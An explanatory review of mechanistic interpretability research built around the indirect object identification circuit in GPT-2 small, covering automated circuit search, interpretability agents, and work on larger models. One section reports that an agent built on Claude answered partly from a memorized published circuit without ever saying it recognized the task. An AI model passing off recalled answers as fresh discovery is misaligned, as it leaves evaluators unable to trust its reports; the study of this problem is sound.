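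None of the nine heads was a negative name mover. It is unclear whether any was a previous token head, because one passage in the appendix lists that class as recovered and another lists it as missing. When the researchers lowered τ to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections and found both classes. It also kept many heads that the IOI team had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Comparing the two circuits can't show whether these are mistakes by the algorithm or parts that the IOI team overlooked.

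The negative name movers are hard to find because they make the model worse at the task. If the search maximizes the logit difference, deleting them counts as an improvement, and ACDC missed them at every threshold with that measure. KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, whether better or worse, but in the main run removing these heads changed the predictions too little to exceed the threshold.

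The researchers also repeated the search at many thresholds and compared ACDC with adapted versions of two older methods. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of a model it can switch off. Head importance scoring ranks parts by their estimated effect. The table below gives each method's AUC, which is roughly the chance that it ranks a connection from the human circuit above one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

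| A cut connection carries | Measure used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from a three-name sentence | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Activations from a three-name sentence | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zeros | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC did best in the setting that Conmy and colleagues recommend and was close to guessing in the other three. They acknowledge that the method is not robust. ACDC did well on the task about years, where one run kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Human researchers had already found all 68, which included all five types of component in their circuit.

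The IOI circuit that researchers found by hand is also an imperfect standard for scoring automated searches. To turn it into a list of connections, Conmy and colleagues linked every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds and added the MLPs, which gave 1,041 connections. On their sentences, this circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. A search's score would fall if it found a real connection missing from the list.

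### Faster searches

ACDC tests connections one at a time, so a full search of GPT-2 small can mean running the prompts through the model almost 33,000 times. Attribution patching, which Nanda had described earlier in 2023, estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (output on the three-name sentence − output on the original) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the result responds to a small change in that output. The calculation needs one forward pass on each sentence and one backward pass, however many parts the model has. It gives only an estimate, because it assumes that a large change has the same effect per unit as a small one.

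Head importance scoring, as Conmy and colleagues adapted it, is almost the same calculation, so the last column of the table gives an early idea of its accuracy, which was lower than ACDC's best score but varied much less between settings. About six months after ACDC, Conmy and two other researchers applied the idea to individual connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. A later version of the method also tracks token positions. Garriga-Alonso used it in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* to identify an IOI circuit in a recurrent language model, which has no attention heads.

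These methods search among a model's existing parts. Cross-layer transcoders instead learn a substitute for the MLPs, which the IOI team had left unexplained. The substitute is made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers can trace which features lead to a given output. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, concluded that such substitutes can find interesting structure "semi-autonomously". It also found hints that different substitutes may break down the same computation differently.

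ACDC is now mainly of historical interest, although Sawant and Krejčí still include it in their review. By 2026, some researchers took the search stage for granted and turned to automating the next stage.

### Agents that explain what heads do

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an AI agent the list of parts in a circuit and had it work out what each part does. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. It could look at where a head attends, translate the intermediate states of the model being studied into likely next words, and patch activations using prompts it wrote. In each round, it interpreted the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped the parts that seemed to have the same function.

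Some of the agent's experiments resemble those a person might design. The agent tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head responds only to acts of giving. In another prompt, it replaced the two people with a company and a client.

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with those from six published analyses, using OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether they matched. The agent did fairly well but did not consistently agree with the human researchers. It also did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and gave its explanation in one step. The IOI test covered 18 heads in six classes, which is the original circuit without its eight backup heads. The agent therefore seems not to have been tested on the class whose members behave least alike.

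The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with earlier researchers. They had described head 2.6 in an IOI circuit from another model, Pythia-160M, as a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### The memorized answer

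Claude could recite much of the IOI circuit without running any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit, it listed the heads by number and described their functions. In the part of the answer they quote, its name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and previous token heads match the published ones exactly. Its duplicate token heads wrongly included 1.4, which is not in the circuit, and 2.2, which is a previous token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

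Recovering this circuit is therefore no longer good evidence that an AI system can discover circuits. The problem is also easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, seldom used the paper's terminology and got some heads wrong despite knowing the published answer. One clue came from the simpler system, which used the paper's term "name mover" to describe head 9.9.

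To find out how far Claude relied on memory, the researchers scrambled the experimental results and mixed them with the real ones:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0 Claude received the real results, and at α = 1 it received only noise. Accuracy fell sharply once α rose above 0.7, so Claude was making some use of the evidence. Noise should have made little difference if it had been answering purely from memory. Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels of noise, where Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or the real pattern may still have been visible.

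This rules out memory as the whole explanation but doesn't show how well Claude would have done without it. Knowing the answer could still help a system interpret good data. An unpublished circuit would be a fairer test, but there would be no human explanation to compare with the result.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where two heads attend, separately swapped those that determine what the heads write, and averaged the two effects. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable heads were within groups than across them. The human grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. By this measure, the agent found some real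 structure, but less than the original team did. The measure covers only which heads belong together, so it can't detect a wrong description of what they do.

### What still depends on human judgment

People chose the task and the starting prompts for all of these systems, and a bad choice can spoil an automated analysis as easily as a manual one. If ACDC's matching prompts were ordinary IOI sentences with different names, both sets would repeat a name. ACDC could then delete the links that wrongly appeared unimportant in the IOI team's early knockouts, and nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

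Software can run thousands of validation tests, but someone has to decide what a circuit must do to pass. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos, 2024) applied a stricter test and found that the IOI circuit fails to match the full model even on benign inputs. How much that matters depends on whether the circuit is meant to explain individual predictions or only average behaviour.

Software has taken over most of the search for relevant parts and can draft explanations of what they do. It can also calculate validation scores, but choosing the behavior, the comparison prompts and the standard of proof still takes judgment. Agents may already do more of this work than the March 2026 study suggests, because much stronger models have come out since Claude Opus 4.1. Those models were probably also trained on more writing about the IOI circuit, so the IOI circuit is a poor test of whether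 they can find a circuit on their own.

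## Applying the same methods to larger models

Researchers have found the parts that produce the answer in a language model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, and have explained some of what those parts do. They have not explained a whole behavior in a model that large, even as fully as the IOI circuit explains one in GPT-2 small.

### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next model in the family, which has 384 attention heads. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads affected the output directly. However, not all of those heads attended to the two names, so the team suspected that they do something more complex than the name movers. The team did not go on to explain how these heads work.

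In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used path patching to trace the circuit in GPT-2 medium. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in all 1,000 of their sentences. They found the same main stages as in GPT-2 small, from duplicate detection through inhibition heads to mover heads.

Negative heads work differently in the larger model. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower Mary's score. The one active negative head in GPT-2 medium, 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers his score, which helps the model choose Mary. This head affected the logit difference more than any other. Someone who knew the circuit in GPT-2 small would have known which types of head to look for, but would have expected 19.1 to lower Mary's score.

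Merullo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a circuit is used for only one task. If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colors, but it is right only 49.6% of the time.

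Duplicate token and induction heads again detect a repetition, this time of "pencil". Content gatherer heads then attend from the last position to the object in the question and direct the mover heads to its color. When the researchers blocked this attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing. In IOI the repeated word is a name the model should avoid copying, while here it is the object whose color is the answer.

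The researchers kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the trace. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Only IOI used the three inhibition heads and the negative head, and only Colored Objects used the three content gatherers. The researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. They had chosen Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to IOI's, and preliminary work on two less similar tasks, predicting a larger number and naming a country's capital, found almost no overlap with IOI.

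The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the right one. The researchers therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head, 19.1, to attend only to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It reached 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head.

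This repair is impractical because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colors. The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help when directed at wrong answers. The effect on the mover heads, which the researchers did not change directly, is more convincing. These heads attended less to the wrong colors, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

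The study found the main heads and explained most of their roles, but it did not establish how much of either behavior those heads would reproduce on their own. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Large and XL, mover heads again seemed to do the copying, but the researchers saw no clear overlap between the two tasks. They note that the larger models have many more mover heads, so the tasks could use different heads and still rely on a similar procedure.

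### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) applied this kind of analysis to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in all.

The researchers wanted a task that smaller models can't do, so they chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high school biology to accounting. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time, a 7-billion-parameter version 26%, and a 1-billion-parameter version 25%. The 7-billion version reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it seems to have some of the knowledge but be unable to express it as a letter. In a simpler test, where the models only had to pick the option that matched a given piece of text,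 Chinchilla was again the only one to beat guessing.

The researchers studied only this last step, from the text of the right answer to its letter, and left the retrieval of facts for later work. With the final rescaling held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from every head and MLP, so they could calculate each part's direct effect without a separate run. They then compared the four letters:

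net effect on a letter = effect on that letter's logit − average effect on A, B, C and D

Suppose a head adds 2 to B's logit, 0.4 to A's and nothing to the others. The average across the four options is 0.6, so the net effect on B is 1.4. Like the logit difference in IOI, the net effect measures the choice among the options but not the decision to answer with a letter.

Across 128 questions from six topics that Chinchilla handles particularly well, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. To test these 45 parts together, the researchers ran the model on one question but replaced the parts' outputs with those from another question, whose correct answer could be a different letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

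That result is much weaker evidence of a complete explanation than the IOI circuit's 87%, though the two sound similar. The 45 parts write the answer, so transplanting their outputs carries over an answer that the rest of the model has already computed. In the IOI test, the circuit's heads had to compute the answer from the sentence with every other head knocked out. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of patching finds a cross-section of a circuit, not all of its parts.

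They sorted the heads into four rough groups:

- Correct letter heads attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and copy it.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Amplification heads seem to strengthen information that is already near the last position.

Most of the 13 MLPs were also specialized, helping strongly when one or two particular letters were correct and having little effect or even doing harm when other letters were. Chinchilla's ability therefore seems to combine a general method with several narrow ones, which is messier than the three steps of the IOI account.

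The researchers concentrated on the correct letter heads, which seem to carry out the general method. In these prompts each letter comes before the text of its option, and information in the model only moves forward, so the position of "B" can't contain information about option B's text. The correct letter heads therefore depend on the content gatherers, a name Merullo and colleagues later borrowed. These attend to the text of the right answer and pass information to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter.

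Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the match depends on a feature for the nth item in a list. They compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions, then tested the compressed version on altered questions. Removing the introduction or changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by prediction error. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads did not seem to contribute.

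The heads therefore use something like "second item in the list", but they also depend on the particular letters A to D. The researchers suggest that lists with these labels may have been much more common in the training text. They wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names were only roughly correct and might not predict what the heads do with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

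Patching one part at a time gave confusing results. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On questions where B was correct, almost all 45 parts seemed to make the right answer less likely. The researchers suspected backup behavior like that in the IOI circuit, or later parts that weaken overconfident answers, but tested neither idea.

Lieberum and colleagues found the parts of the model that write the answer's letter and partly explained one group of them. They identified some of the heads and MLPs that feed this group, but did not explain how the content gatherers pick out the text of the right answer, which is the harder part of answering the question. They describe the rest of the circuit as "still undiscovered".

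Nanda, a co-author who says he was not a main contributor, wrote that the standard techniques kept working and "nothing fundamentally broke at scale". He also called the project a "many month manual slog". He guessed that such explanations are messy at every scale, so researchers could study this messiness in small models, where experiments are faster. The IOI circuit supports this guess, since even in GPT-2 small the position signal depends heavily on the word "and".

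### Whether architecture matters more than size

Many researchers expect larger models to spread each behavior over more components, which would make circuits harder to find. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than the number of parameters.

Every head in GPT-2 and the Pythia models computes its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 by removing heads in order of importance until the IOI logit difference had fallen by 80%.

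| Model | Attention | Normal logit difference | Heads removed for 80% damage | Layer of the top head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Separate | 0.290 | 5 | 8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Separate | 0.408 | 2 | 12 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Separate | 0.546 | 3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 0.389 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1.368 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 0.791 | 1 | 0 |

The number of heads does not rise steadily with size in either family. The difference between the families was larger on other tasks. To do the same damage on random repeated sequences, Venkatesh had to remove 22 and 28 heads from the two larger Pythia models, but only two to six from the Qwen models. For factual recall, tested on facts that every model in a family recalled correctly, the number of heads was 50 to 135 for Pythia and one for Qwen.

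These counts don't fairly measure how simple the circuits are. According to Venkatesh, removing a shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so removing one key-value head disrupts six query heads, while removing one head from Pythia affects only that head.

The models also did the task weakly. A logit difference of 0.29 means that the model gives the right name only 1.3 times the probability of the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for GPT-2 small. Venkatesh counts any positive average logit difference as solving the task.

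In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in layer 0. A head in that layer receives only the raw tokens, so it may do general processing that most tasks need. If so, removing it would damage IOI without revealing much about how the model chooses a name. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer caused no damage, but this doesn't rule out general damage from removing a head in the first layer. The study also seems to have zeroed the heads' values, the kind of knockout that gave the original IOI team noisy results.

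Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and that a proper test would train matched models with and without grouped attention. The study located heads that the models depend on but did not explain what those heads do. It gives some reason to doubt that circuits always spread out as models grow. But most large commercial models use grouped attention or something similar, and a behavior that fails when one component is missing is not necessarily easy to understand.

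### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers changed the units of analysis when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids using whole heads and MLPs as units because each one has many unrelated roles. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Haiku's transcoder has up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token.

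For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph of the features that led to the output. The strength of a connection is

activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. This simple sum works because the researchers freeze every head's attention at the values it had on that prompt.

| | IOI circuit | Attribution graph |
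|---|---|---|
| Units | Whole attention heads | Features that stand in for MLPs |
| MLPs | Left running and unexplained | The main object of study |
| Where heads attend | Partly explained | Taken as given |
| Coverage | Average over many similar sentences | One prompt |

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that skipped Texas. To check the longer route in Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

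Researchers can also learn from the method that their expectations were wrong. They set out to show that Haiku does not plan its rhymes, but found that features for possible rhyming words were active before the line began.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the one-quarter figure is not comparable to a faithfulness score. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

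A faithfulness score would be largely uninformative here, because each graph includes error nodes that correct any difference between the substitute and the real model, so the two match exactly on the prompt being studied. Without these corrections, the largest substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. Haiku refused a scrambled request to write malware, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

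Freezing attention is a serious drawback for a task like IOI. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". Their graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because the name came earlier, but not why the heads attended to it. They concede that one could see this as "a kind of regression", since earlier work on induction heads had explained why they attend to such words. An attribution graph of an IOI sentence would presumably have the same gap. It would connect the first "Mary" to the output without explaining why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John".

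Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap four months later. They expanded each head's queries and keys into features:

attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature × key feature × how well the head matches them) + remaining terms

The remaining terms include errors and fixed biases. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads responded partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead.

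They also returned to multiple choice, with a question about the year World War II ended. Features for a correct answer were active on the text of the right option, and a fairly small set of heads attended to them. The researchers could change the model's answer by suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. This goes further than the Chinchilla study, although in a different model. But they could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

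Something like the backup effect also reappeared. To change the "Aunt Sally" prediction, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as in the Hydra effect, but they left a detailed study to future work.

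Attribution graphs explain parts of how a commercial model produces individual answers. They do not explain a behavior across a whole set of prompts, which was the aim of the IOI work. Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model even in early 2025, and the company's best models of late 2026 are far more capable. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for making these graphs for open-weights models, so outside researchers no longer need access to Claude to use the method.

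### Models trained to have simple circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

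The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. As in the IOI work, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average, but they took the average over the training text instead of over similar sentences. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

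One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the current position. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

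The whole circuit has 12 nodes, mostly individual neurons or channels, and nine connections, each a single weight. By comparison, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together contain about five million parameters.

Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far to track how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is a better prediction than the IOI team got from its adversarial sentences, because the mechanism explains the failure.

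The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. For these simple tasks, they found and explained the parts and came close to accounting for the whole behavior. But the string circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the model, so a full explanation of the task is still far from a full explanation of those components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is somewhat encouraging because it reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

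Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match frontier models. Keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is already difficult. To get around this, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer, but they describe the results as preliminary. In a comment on leogao's 2025 forum post, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could extend to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. He presumed these would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

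## How 2023 writers cited the circuit as proof that models can be understood

Wang and colleagues ended their abstract by saying that their work on GPT-2 small "provides evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large ML models is feasible" and points toward explaining larger models and more complex tasks.

"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't specify whether the claim that large models can be understood means that researchers can explain particular behaviors inside them or that they can explain the models as a whole. One explained behavior in a small model is decent evidence that researchers can explain some others, but weak evidence that they can explain everything a model does. The paper's confidence also varies. Its discussion section opens by saying that the researchers "isolated, understood and validated" a set of heads, then lists several components they do not understand.

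They justified studying one narrow task in one model by comparing it to biologists' close study of model organisms, such as the fruit fly, whose findings often hold for other species. The case for generalizing is weaker for networks, because language models resemble each other only as far as their designs and training text are similar, whereas flies and people inherited many of the same genes. Nanda uses the term "universality" in his glossary for the hypothesis that the same circuits appear in different models. He thinks the boldest version, in which a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn, is probably false.

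Wang and colleagues claimed only that the phenomena they describe are likely to occur more broadly, and they were largely right. Researchers found self-repair and the main stages of the circuit in other models, though details such as the role of the negative heads generalized less well.

### Nanda's argument that models have structure

Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's early transformer papers and joined Google DeepMind in 2023, actively advocated for the result. He was close to the project, and Wang and colleagues thank him for feedback. Nanda praised the circuit as "maybe the third example" of a well-understood one in a real model, which also shows how few examples the field had. The circuit was well understood compared with anything else in a language model at the time, but not by the standard of the paper's own completeness test.

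Nanda's glossary also classes the IOI circuit as end-to-end, meaning that it runs from the model's input to its output. Curve detectors are not end-to-end, because they end at neurons inside an image classifier. Studying an end-to-end circuit is an advantage of the IOI work, since researchers already know what the words at both ends mean and only have to interpret the steps in between.

In a February 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Nanda described the core of the field as taking one trained model and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. This goal is much more ambitious than explaining one behavior. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether findings from small models would hold for large ones, Nanda said this was an empirical question with little data so far. His main evidence was that he and his colleagues had found induction heads in every transformer they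 had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

Later that year, in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said the field starts from a "bold hypothesis" that networks contain real structure. On this view, networks learn algorithms during training, and the ones that fit their architecture most naturally also make sense to people. He said that a deep conviction that models are comprehensible drives much of his research, and that when an experiment goes well, he tries to break his own hypothesis in case he is being wishful.

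In that interview, he was most confident about the algorithm in a one-layer network he had studied himself. The network does modular addition, as on a clock where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. The result is beautiful, but the network was trained only for this task, so it is a poor guide to a language model with thousands of unrelated abilities.

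Nanda argued the general point most directly in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue with skeptics of the field. He wrote that models seem to have "real, underlying structure that can be understood". If models were only a mess inside, he argued, researchers would not have found induction heads or the "French neuron", which activates on French text.

One skeptic replied that induction heads do not exist either, at least in the sense of heads whose behavior induction explains well. Participants estimated that replacing such heads with code that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the performance lost by averaging the heads out. The skeptic also suspected that many neurons look roughly like French neurons but that each does something more specific. Nanda agreed that there are several such neurons and that the label is too simple.

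He then argued more carefully that, before anyone looked, language models could have been anything from incomprehensible to clean and sparse, and that induction heads are evidence that they are not incomprehensible, and perhaps not very clean either. The skeptic accepted that models have more structure than random networks but thought the field needed a much higher standard, such as explaining 99% of a large model's performance.

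The IOI circuit could support this argument in the same way as induction heads, with the same weakness. Finding it rules out the most pessimistic view but doesn't show how much of a model researchers can explain. The circuit also contributed indirectly, because researchers first noticed head 10.7, the copy suppression head, as one of its negative name movers. That head was Nanda's best example of a component explained across ordinary text.

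### From an attempt to a finished result

Wang and colleagues called their work the largest end-to-end "attempt" at reverse-engineering a natural behavior in a language model. Conmy and colleagues dropped that word when they introduced ACDC in 2023, writing that several recent works had "reverse-engineered nontrivial behaviors" of transformers. They listed IOI among the behaviors with a known end-to-end circuit. Conmy was an author of both papers, so he knew the gaps in the IOI explanation well. The stronger wording suited the new paper's purpose, because testing an automated search requires a known answer to compare its results with. Elsewhere, Conmy and colleagues wrote more carefully that circuits capture "the majority" of a behavior.

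Some later descriptions make stronger claims than the 2023 ones. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) says the IOI study "systematically demonstrated" that transformer models rely on distinct subnetworks to resolve indirect objects accurately, but Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit in only one model and taken a preliminary look at a second. "Distinct" is also doubtful, because most of the heads GPT-2 medium uses for IOI also help it name the colors of objects.

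Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, an undated university course page, claims more than the paper does when it credits works from 2022 with exploring "the entire circuit", although the IOI circuit failed the hardest tests of completeness. The page is more modest about the tasks, which it calls synthetic, while the paper's title places the work "in the wild". Both descriptions are fair, since the model is real but the sentences come from templates.

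The circuit's use in teaching probably helped make it seem fully explained. The TransformerLens tutorial uses it as the worked example, and Nanda often used it to explain the field. A student who reruns the main experiments sees the name mover heads copy "Mary" within minutes, but has to look further to find the sets of heads for which the explanation fails.

### What follows from one success

These writers used the circuit to support three claims that are easy to run together:

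- Some behaviors of language models depend on a sparse structure that researchers can find.
- The methods that revealed the IOI circuit also work on other tasks.
- Researchers can eventually explain whole models in this way.

One good example is enough to support the claim about sparse structure, even if the task is easy. Nanda made a similar point in a forum review about 14 months after the paper came out. He valued the work partly for revealing strange phenomena, such as backup heads and negative heads, and noted that a single example is enough to prove that such a thing exists. Another reviewer, who had helped with the response to the conference referees, also counted the result as evidence that researchers can find small circuits in real language models, but thought this particular circuit was probably incomplete and too closely fitted to the average logit difference.

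More recent measurements support the claim that the structure is sparse. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) calculates how few of GPT-2 small's 144 heads can perform the task. On its scale, no single head scores above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, but a set of three reaches 0.9. Reaching 0.95 requires four, at least among the candidate heads searched.

The same study covers five models that Stanford researchers trained with GPT-2 small's design, varying only the random seed. Two or three heads are enough to reach 0.95 in these models, so the sparseness is not an accident of one training run. Conmy had remarked in 2022 that the Stanford models all seemed to do IOI in the same way. However, identifying three heads does not explain how the models do IOI, and Wang and colleagues needed many more heads to trace where the name movers get their information.

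Finding one circuit is weak evidence of how common such circuits are, because success depends heavily on the choice of task. Suppose only one behavior in 50 has a circuit that researchers can find. A team that picked behaviors at random would usually fail, but a team that looked for a clearly defined behavior with a simple rule might well succeed at once. The second team might also succeed at once if half of all behaviors had such circuits, so its success would do little to distinguish the two cases. The IOI team acknowledged this problem when it called its approach "streetlight interpretability". Nanda takes a middle position in his glossary, writing that a surprising number of behaviors depend on only a few parts of the model, but many do not.

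One success cannot show that the methods work on other tasks, but other researchers soon added more cases. Conmy and colleagues describe several analyses that followed much the same steps. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the task about the years of a war and attributed the comparison of the two years to MLPs in the later layers, a kind of component the IOI team had left unexplained. Heimersheim and Janiak studied how a smaller transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

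Together with the Chinchilla study of July 2023, these cases are good evidence that patching works on a range of short, well-defined tasks. They are less independent than they look, since Variengien worked on both the IOI circuit and the circuit that handles years. The researchers also generally chose clearly defined behaviors because those are easier to interpret, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a behavior chosen for practical reasons rather than for its clarity.

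Nanda became less enthusiastic about collecting circuits. Soon after the IOI paper came out, he counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. In his review, he wrote that this line of research was reaching diminishing returns, though he would still like at least ten in small and medium-sized models.

The IOI result does not show that whole models can be understood, partly because it covers only one narrow kind of sentence, a restriction that made the work possible. Nanda credits the paper with starting this style of research, which he considers less ambitious than understanding what a component does across all text, but much easier. The same head may do different jobs in different contexts, and studying a narrow set of sentences lets researchers ignore all but one of them. To explain a whole model, they would have to account for everything they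 had ignored, and they have no list of all the behaviors that would need explaining.

Conmy and colleagues note that researchers had explained some small models on every input in their training distribution, as Nanda did for modular addition, but they call doing the same for language models "currently intractable".

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that it would soon be feasible to build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements. Researchers would use mechanistic interpretability to study a model's internals, then distill what they found into formal representations that they could reason about. The IOI circuit gives this argument little support, because a safety proof has to account for anything in the system that could make it unsafe, and the IOI team could not account for everything behind a choice between two names. But the limits of one analysis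 by hand do not refute the argument, which concerns the whole field and depends heavily on AI systems doing much of the work.

### How Nanda's view had changed by 2025

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described his change of mind as a move "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". When he entered the field, he had thought it plausible that researchers could learn what every neuron in a model does and how the neurons fit together. He still thought it had been right to see how far that ambition would go, but said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Wiblin, the host, called the most ambitious vision "probably dead" in his summary of the interview.

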